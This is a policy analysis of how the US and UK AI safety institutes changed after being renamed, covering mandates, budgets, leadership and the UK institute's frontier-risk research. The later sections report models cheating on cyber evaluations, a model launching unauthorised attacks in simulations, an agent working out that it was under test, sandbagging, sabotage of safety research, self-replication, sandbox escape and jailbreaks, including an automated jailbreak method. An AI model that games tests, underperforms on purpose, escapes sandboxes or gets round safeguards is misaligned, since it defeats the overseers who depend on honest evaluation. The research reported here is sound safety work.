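Giving the job to technical experts has some advantages. NIST has long taken part in international standards work, and if a foreign law required a useless test, people who design tests would be well placed to explain why it was useless. Lutnick's wording also implies that some foreign regulation might be necessary. But a testing body depends on other people trusting its measurements. If the center told a European regulator that an American model posed little risk, the regulator would now have to ask whether this was a finding or a negotiating position. The center's staff would also have to ask foreign institutes for help with evaluations while their own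 government opposed the laws those evaluations might support.

### What the White House added

Trump's January order led to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The president's science office wrote it after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan contains over 90 recommended actions, and NIST counts more than 25 that name it directly. Some of these fall to the center and others to the rest of the agency, chiefly its Information Technology Laboratory. They include the following:

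- Build evaluations related to national security, and update them as necessary.
- Evaluate Chinese frontier models for alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and publish the results where appropriate.
- Help to create security standards for data centers that run advanced AI.
- Publish guidelines that let federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems, and hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations.
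- Measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture.
- Work with the AI and cyber-security industries to include AI in standards and plans for responding to incidents, a task that Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, trace to the plan's concern for critical services if AI systems fail.

The instruction on Chinese censorship is striking after what Lutnick said in June, because to carry it out the center has to decide what counts as a politically slanted answer and measure how often a model gives one. The Trump administration evidently did not object to government scientists studying political bias in AI when the models were Chinese. Kyle, by contrast, had told the British institute to stay out of bias and freedom of speech altogether.

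The plan also required NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that helps organisations identify and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. The center does not manage this framework. NIST was to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction does not mention bias itself, so a narrow revision could keep the framework's description of managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. In March 2026, eight months after the plan, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

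In the same presentation Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, set out its five focus areas:

- Support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.
- Shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.
- Track the strategic competition between the United States and China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

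Nothing on this list is about protecting people from dangerous AI, except possibly "secure deployment". Adoption now comes first, though Lutnick had mentioned it only in connection with foreign systems. The center was planning workshops on what keeps hospitals, schools and banks from using AI, and intended to choose some of its evaluation projects by whether they would lower those barriers. It was also preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can harm the company that owns the better model, a very different risk from those that led governments to set up AI safety institutes.

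The later slides make the center look much more like its predecessor. They describe evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and "privileged access" to models before and after release. Some developers had also waived their terms of service so that government testers could try to break the models' safeguards. The focus areas may partly reflect the chief of staff's strong incentive to open with the president's priorities when addressing a committee of outside advisers in 2026.

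On 2 June, just over two months after the presentation, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from Trump, put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than the center, in charge of important new work on the secure deployment of frontier models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in its AI testing unit. Senator Budd's office cites that article in its letter. The center still had its six tasks, but it was no longer the obvious lead agency for frontier AI.

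### Is there a place for loss of control?

Lutnick did not mention AI systems that escape human control in any of his six tasks. Biden's order, by contrast, had listed three ways a powerful model could threaten security: by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, or evading human control through deception. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks cover weapons and cyber-attacks but not deception. Kyle had called loss of control a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs".

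A determined researcher could still use Lutnick's text to justify work on the subject. A model that resists being shut down may threaten national security as much as one that explains how to make nerve agents. Lutnick wrote "covert, malicious behavior" about foreign systems, but the phrase is also quite a good description of a model that deceives its operators. The research methods overlap too, since searching for a backdoor and testing whether a model behaves worse when its inputs suggest it is unobserved both involve looking for behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

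The Action Plan provided firmer support by proposing a research programme on AI control, robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA together with the center and the National Science Foundation. The White House presented this mainly as a matter of reliability, because a system is hard to use in defence if nobody can explain its behaviour. NIST did not include the programme among the tasks it picked out in March 2026.

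The instruction on incident response went further in practice. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". In October the center joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with what Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) calls "rogue AI agents". NIST lists the center's guidance under incidents in training and evaluation, so it applies to models not yet released to the public.

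By late 2026, the center was working on loss of control under a general instruction to prepare for AI failures, which is a weaker basis for the work than an explicit task. Preparing for an incident is also different from testing in advance whether a model is likely to cause one.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second renaming came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thought made the technology sound fake, and had little to do with the center itself. He said so at the United Nations in September 2026, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal basis for the new name is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on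 29 September.

The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in letters, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The order defines super intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI, so an ordinary program that recommends films counts. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

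NIST last changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. By mid-October the NSA (2026) was using the center's new name in its announcement of the incident guidance, so the center became CAISSI within two and a half weeks of the order.

The order explains why the name includes "Super Intelligence", but not why it adds "Advancing" or puts innovation before standards. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation.

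By most accounts, the president's motive was public relations. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centers and hoped that a new label would help. But in a YouGov poll that week, only 9% preferred "super intelligence", while 53% preferred "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied, although several were still using both terms in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

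The center's new name is confusing to anyone who follows AI safety. It includes the word "superintelligence", and superintelligence in the usual sense is the main subject of warnings about loss of control, but the center's task list still omits that risk.

The six tasks on NIST's current page for the center match Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick had twice named the Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner in work on standards, and the page now refers to "NIST staff" instead. This may matter inside the agency, since the laboratory has its own AI programme, but it does not change the center's purpose. The page omits Lutnick's complaint about censorship and still uses the name "Department of Defense", which Trump had also ordered agencies to replace.

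### Did the core mission survive?

Some advocates of AI safety were relieved in June 2025. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security go together (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). FedScoop also wrote that the body's primary role looked more or less the same.

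Carson had reason to be generous, because he wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, and a Republican Congress would more readily support something Trump had chosen to keep. Carson's organisation's statement points out that NIST's work on frontier AI began during Trump's first term. But the documents support much of his view. The center kept the voluntary agreements, the evaluations of cyber and biological risks and the taskforce, and the government could have closed the institute in January if it had wanted to end this work.

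Others saw a change of purpose. The Verge described a move away from overall safety and towards national security and opposition to foreign regulation. Carvao more mildly described a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Later events support this view. The Action Plan made the center partly responsible for spreading AI through the economy, and by March 2026 most of the center's stated focus areas concerned adoption or competition.

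Lutnick's statement also supports the critics, because it contains nothing like the Biden institute's central argument that innovation depends on safety. He described standards as something that had held innovators back, and security as a condition their products should meet along the way. Carson's remark about innovation and security is closer to the old view than anything Lutnick wrote.

Carson was mostly right about the center's methods, and the critics about its aims. Both can be right because a test of whether a model can break into a network looks much the same whether the tester wants to protect the public or stay ahead of China. The aims matter more when a test finds a problem. The center might, for example, find a serious danger in an unreleased American model when delaying its release would let a Chinese competitor catch up. The Biden-era documents at least implied that safety should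 come first in such a case. Lutnick's six tasks don't specify whether safety or competition with China takes priority.

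## What happened to staff, leadership and money?

The UK institute has grown since it was renamed, while the US center has struggled to keep a director. By late 2026 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and a planned budget of £60 million a year, with further funding to come. The US center had about $10 million a year and an acting head who was also running NIST. The new names explain little of this gap, because most of the changes have other plausible causes, such as new political leaders, cuts across the US government and a series of AI security incidents in 2026.

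### People and money in Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed the UK institute until July 2026. All entries in this table come from official documents.

| | Before the renaming of February 2025 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 (early 2024); over 30 (May 2024) | Over 100 (mid-2026) |
| Money | £100 million to start the Taskforce (2023) | £66 million for 2025/26; £60 million a year planned from 2026/27; £120 million extra announced in October 2026 |
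| Director | Oliver Ilott (at the first anniversary) | Adam Beaumont, interim (June 2026); Henry de Zoete (September 2026); de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (November 2026) |
| Department | DSIT | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 |

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May, according to the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The growth may be slightly overstated, because "technical staff" could include engineers whom the earlier counts of "researchers" left out.

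A staff count from February 2025, when Kyle changed the institute's name, would show how much of the hiring came afterwards. If the institute had met its target, it had 50 to 60 technical staff at that point and has roughly doubled since. If it has not grown under the new name, it must have tripled in the nine months before the change, which is unlikely. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a minister telling Parliament in February 2024 of "roughly 200 officials", but that figure is not comparable because he was also counting the department's AI policy staff.

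Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute did this hiring while paying less than the private sector. It could instead offer early access to models and priority on more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. Few places outside the AI companies can match that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for instance by turning the institute into a research funder, though it already has more than £15 million for grants.

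The budget has been less steady than the staffing. On 4 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year. It is hard to say whether this was a rise, because the £100 million of 2023 was start-up money for the Taskforce, not an annual budget.

That October, DSIT (2025) set out its plans up to 2029/30. The institute was to get £60 million a year for four years, 9% less in cash than it had in 2025/26. If prices rose by 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy only what £56.5 million bought in the first year. Meanwhile, the department's research budget was to grow faster than inflation, and the allocation for ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, was to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million a year. The institute's settlement was not generous for a body that Kyle had called critical to dealing with dangerous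 AI. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", but warned that all the figures were a guide and that it might move money between years.

The government changed course a year later. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Its annual budget would be about £100 million if the Treasury spread the money over the three financial years from April 2027, or £84 million if it spread the money over five.

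The institute probably got the new money more because of recent events than because of its name. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding with security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act. The Treasury listed the £120 million under "AI Security", next to a cyber-defence programme and a new centre for finding software vulnerabilities, and a minister may find it easier to win money under that heading than under "AI safety". But the renamed institute had received a flat settlement a year earlier, so the word "security" clearly wasn't enough by itself to win an increase.

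The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute also studies biological risks, so the lab may compete with it for a small pool of specialists.

### Who runs the British institute?

Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell are now the institute's directors. They signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as directors, and the institute posted it on 30 November. De Zoete was a director by early September.

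The UK institute has changed directors several times. Oliver Ilott was director when he and Leung looked back on its first twelve months in *Our First Year*. By June 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director. The institute had links with GCHQ before it had "security" in its name, though a director from an intelligence agency suits that name.

The scientific leadership was more stable, which is better evidence of how people inside the institute felt about the renaming. Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Jade Leung led the research in May 2024, and all three still held senior posts there in June 2026, sixteen months after the name changed. Ian Hogarth was still chair. Yarin Gal, a research director in 2024, is not on the institute's 2026 list of leaders, but that list may be incomplete. If the government's new priorities had appalled the scientists, at least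 some of the most senior would probably have left sooner, because with their experience they could easily have found work elsewhere.

Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer and her role as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She remained as vice-chair and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Losing a full-time technical chief is a setback for the institute, but nothing connects it with the renaming nineteen months earlier.

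By then the institute had also changed departments. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and distributed its work among other ministries. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved there too. (At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, but this looks like a footer that nobody had updated.)

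Burnham also created an AI Taskforce close to his office to drive the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth. It is unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce. Leung now advises the new one on security.

The move partly restored an older arrangement, because Hogarth had reported directly to the prime minister when he took over the Taskforce in 2023. The institute had not been at arm's length from politicians in between, either. After the renaming, a minister told Parliament that the institute "reports directly to me", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

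In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter sent to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited until that week for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess. A change of department that summer may explain some of the delay. Byrne copied the letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

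### Departures in Washington

The American record depends much more on press reports, so this table marks each entry.

| | Before the renaming of June 2025 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Job cuts across NIST in early 2025 (reported) | A "tiny" division with further departures (reported) |
| Money | Up to $10 million, in the 2024 budget (official) | $10 million a year (reported, November 2026) |
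| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, from February 2024 (official) to February 2025 (reported) | A director dismissed within days, April 2026; Chris Fall, until July 2026; NIST's head, acting, since then (all reported) |
| Answers to | NIST, in the Commerce Department (official) | NIST and Commerce (official); also the White House, informally (reported) |

Elizabeth Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. She had come from Biden's White House, and people in that position often leave when the president changes.

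Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, meaning people still in their first year or two in the job. In early March NIST dismissed only about 70 across the whole agency. Most people at NIST do not work on frontier AI, so neither number shows how many staff the institute lost. The Trump administration was dismissing probationary staff throughout the government, regardless of what they worked on. The institute was especially vulnerable because it was little more than a year old and many of its staff must have been recent hires.

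Kelly's departure, the layoffs and the renaming all followed from the change of president. The renaming cannot have caused the other two, because they came months before Lutnick changed the name in June.

The turnover in 2026 is harder to explain. In April the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Chris Fall took over and stayed for about three months. His resignation became public on 20 July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

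Fall was in charge when Trump's executive order of 2 June gave other agencies important new work on frontier models, and he left seven weeks later. He may have concluded that the job was shrinking, but the timing does not prove it. The name change is an unlikely reason, since it happened more than a year before he left. Lutnick's new mandate could have mattered more if the center's leaders and the White House disagreed about how to carry it out.

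Competition for talent may have contributed too. The center recruits from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies, but has very little money. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, a modest assumption in this field, the center's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. ABC News reports that staff have left, but it is not clear how many the center has replaced. It is therefore also unclear whether the center has shrunk, or by how much.

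### One-eighth of the British budget

ABC News puts the US center's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That matches the £60 million DSIT planned for 2026/27, which is worth about $80 million at $1.34 to the pound, the rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026. At the same rate, the previous year's £66 million would be worth about $89 million, making the US fraction closer to one-ninth. If the Treasury's extra money brings the British institute to £100 million a year, the US center will have about one-thirteenth as much.

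The comparison is rough because the two budgets cover different things. Some of the British money goes to outside researchers as grants, but even if the institute paid all £15 million of its grants out of a single year's budget, it would have £45 million left, about six times the American total. The British institute also has priority access to public computers. The US center can do more than $10 million would normally buy if the other agencies on its taskforce lend it their laboratories and specialists.

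The American shortage began before Trump returned to office. In March 2024, under Biden, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, and the center was getting the same amount in 2026. Inflation has reduced its value, and the models the center has to test have become far more capable and numerous. The renaming neither cut the budget in dollar terms nor brought the increase that the center's supporters had hoped for. In 2026, OpenAI was among those who asked policymakers to give the center more money, which is unusual for a company whose products the center tests.

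### Closer to the White House

The US center still officially belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House seems to have been involved in running it since about April 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick invited two White House officials that spring to manage the center jointly with his department. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If that date is right, Fall spent most or all of his three months under this shared management.

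By October the administration planned to go further and move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Four weeks later two former government officials described a looser arrangement to ABC News, saying that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, but both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer ABC's specific questions.

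The two sides also gave The Information different explanations. A senior Commerce official emphasised Lutnick's invitation. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. That same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" and told him to coordinate AI work across the government, so the center may soon have to satisfy him too.

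Critics told ABC News that the White House might politicise technical judgments on subjects such as cyber-security and bioweapons, or soften findings that the industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy nonprofit, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in these areas.

Political pressure could always have reached the center through the Commerce Department. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is a member of Trump's cabinet and had already instructed the center to secure American dominance in AI standards. But NIST's standing as a technical agency gave the center's staff some protection, which reporting directly to the White House weakens. The direct reporting line also creates a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under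 a voluntary safety pact. If the center found that one of those companies had released a dangerous model, it would be reporting to a White House that wanted the pact to look like a success.

Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The case for prominence is reasonable, because the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and its results are of little use if they reach decision-makers too late. Staying inside NIST had not protected the center's position either, as the June order showed. The case for more funding is weaker, because Congress sets the budget, which was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly became involved.

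The Treasury gave the British institute £120 million three months after Burnham moved it closer to his own office, which supporters of the American arrangement could cite in its defense. But the incidents of 2026 probably explain that money better, and Burnham moved the institute openly, with a named minister whom MPs can question. The American reporting line is informal and the officials involved are anonymous, so if someone in the White House asked the center to tone down a finding, Congress would have trouble working out who it was.

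## Did the UK institute keep working on frontier risks?

The UK institute did more work on frontier risks after February 2025 than before. AISI lists 25 posts about its work from the year before the renaming and 72 from the 20 months after, about 70% more per month. Posts vary a lot in size and the staff had grown, so the subjects of the posts are better evidence of the institute's focus than their number. The institute kept working in every area it had tested in 2024 and greatly expanded its research on loss of control and on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

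| Risk area | Before the renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Hacking puzzles (May 2024) | Simulated attacks on whole networks; comparison of open-weight and closed models (July 2026) |
| Biology and chemistry | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) | Two studies of biological AI tools (October 2026) |
| Safeguards | Principles for evaluating them (February 2025) | Frontier AI Trends Report (December 2025); automated attack method (February 2026) |
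| Loss of control | Plans for "safety cases" (August 2024) | Tests of self-replication (spring 2025); simulations with GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Alignment | No post devoted to it | Tests of three Claude models (November 2025); 60 funded projects (February 2026) |

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after Kyle changed its name, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Its research agenda, published on 6 May, paired a list of risks with work on remedies: safeguards, alignment and AI control. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its operators, for example by having a second system check its actions.

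The institute's emphasis on remedies was fairly new. When it reviewed its first year in November 2024, it wrote mostly about building tests to find out whether the most powerful models were dangerous. Its current mission includes both testing and remedies.

### Cyber-attacks

In spring 2024 the institute measured AI models' hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or file to find a hidden string of text. It let each model run code, issue commands and edit files, then counted the puzzles the model solved (AISI, 2024). The best models solved more than half of a set designed for high-school students.

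These puzzles are easy to score because each has one exact answer, but a real attacker has to get through a whole network. In a talk dated 9 February 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how the institute was moving to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the model to find and exploit in sequence. The institute was renamed five days later, so it had chosen its main cyber test of the following year before the change.

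In early 2026 AISI ran seven models through two such ranges. In April it then tested two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from beginning to end. The institute also reported that the length of cyber tasks models can finish on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up.

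Two of the institute's other findings make such scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make them look more skilled than they are. It also found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a test with a low limit makes them look less skilled than they are. The institute chose to publish both problems, which makes its other numbers more credible.

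The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in August 2026 and had resumed most evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It uses test scores to give a warning that a hospital or a bank could act on.

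The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it and largely gives up the chance to watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards. Defenders therefore benefit from any delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. If the delay is six months, defenders have that long to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can use the same abilities without safeguards.

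To measure this delay, AISI gave an open-weight model a set of tests, found the closed frontier model with the most similar results, and counted the months between the two releases. It did this with two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The institute has 96 such tasks but used only these 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models.

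The second was a range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the researchers recorded the average number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
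| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The institute's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 well. It slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking. But the lag that matters to defenders is the best open-weight model's, because attackers can choose which model to download.

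The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Measured by the midpoint of each range, defenders' preparation time fell from eight months to five and a half. An organisation that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system would usually have finished in time under the old lag, but often would not under the new one.

The trend is less certain than the current figure. The earlier range comes from similar tests that the institute ran internally, and the newer one from only two models. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders or defensive software, although 17 months earlier Ghanem had described plans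 to include defensive tools. The researchers did not tune their set-up to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much weaker a model is, so the gap in ability may have grown even while the lag shrank. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched the abilities of February's closed models, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had pulled far ahead in April. An open-weight model would have had to match those two between August and November to keep the lag within four to seven months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not done so by late July, when a joint British and American test put it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

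The prices in the study are at least as worrying as the dates. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford to try many more targets, which a comparison of release dates doesn't show. Safeguards also rarely hindered the researchers.

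The institute pointed out that people can run open-weight models privately and adapt them, and that some of its own safety research depends on them. It did not conclude that developers should stop releasing them. It advised organisations to get the basics of cyber-security right and to use AI in their own defence. All of this fits the ordinary sense of "security", and people who feared the new name had not expected the institute to neglect hacking.

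### Biology and chemistry

The institute's best-known biological result under its old name comes from November 2024, when it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the model, when given software for analysing biological data, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The same skill is useful for medical research and for making a pathogen more dangerous.

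On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies that were more concerned with prevention. In the first, researchers examined whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This is one of the few protections that might still work after a model's parameters are released, because the model never learned the material. They found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. In the second, researchers tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do that reliably, developers gain less by restricting who can download such tools.

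No earlier title on the institute's list mentions biology or chemistry, even though the institute had been testing models for both since at least April 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the renaming. Laboratories have good reason not to disclose which models can help with a biological weapon, and Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not discuss some results publicly. The gap does make the institute's work in this area much harder for outsiders to judge than its work on hacking, and they can hardly judge its work on chemistry at all.

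### Safeguards and the Trends Report

The institute published its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* on 4 February 2025, ten days before the renaming. Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and the institute expected them to become more important as models improved. It had already found, in the November 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that publicly available jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) worked in most cases.

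The institute covered frontier risks again in its Frontier AI Trends Report of 18 December 2025, its first public analysis of trends. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The tests began in November 2023, so the report combined results from before and after the renaming, which suggests that the renaming did not interrupt the institute's main measurements.

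The report mainly measures safeguards by how long the institute's own specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. That time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is an improvement because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience for hours of work. But the specialists eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and some systems were much better protected than others.

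A larger exercise had similar results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, or about one in every 29 attempts. No model resisted every attempt. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours of expert work needed for a jailbreak are a weaker barrier if software can do that work, so the Trends Report's most encouraging figure may already be out of date.

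### Loss of control and alignment

Before the renaming, the institute's work on loss of control was largely preparatory. It had tested how well models act as agents, and in August 2024 it announced plans to sketch safety cases for systems more advanced than any that existed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute wanted its safety cases to focus on loss of control and autonomy.

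After the renaming, the institute began to measure the relevant abilities. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for signs that a model could copy itself to other computers without help. It published its first four posts on AI control between April and December 2025. In March 2026 it added a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run them.

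These tests measure what a model could do, but a capable model may still behave well, so the institute also looked at what models actually do when they have the chance. In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests of three Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released, so early access was evidently not limited to tests for misuse. In April 2026 it described how it checks whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

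Such tests are less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. In April 2026 the institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of the research. A model that knows this much might behave well only because it is being tested. The institute has also studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and compared ten methods of detecting it.

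Alignment research received the clearest new funding commitment. The institute and a coalition of partners fund outside researchers through the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If the whole sum went to those 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, more than twice the maximum the institute had offered for its "systemic safety" grants in 2024. The £27 million includes the partners' contributions, so the British government's share is smaller. Still, ministers would not have let the institute assemble an international group of funders for alignment research if they had wanted it to drop the subject.

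### From testing to warning

By autumn 2026 the institute had begun to doubt that testing finished models was enough. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, it argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. A pre-deployment evaluation comes too late if the model has already caused harm inside the company building it.

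The institute proposed to work with developers and other governments on better technical practices, which might later become formal standards. Burnham had promised such principles and standards at the United Nations three weeks earlier. The institute said it was not trying to impose requirements on anyone.

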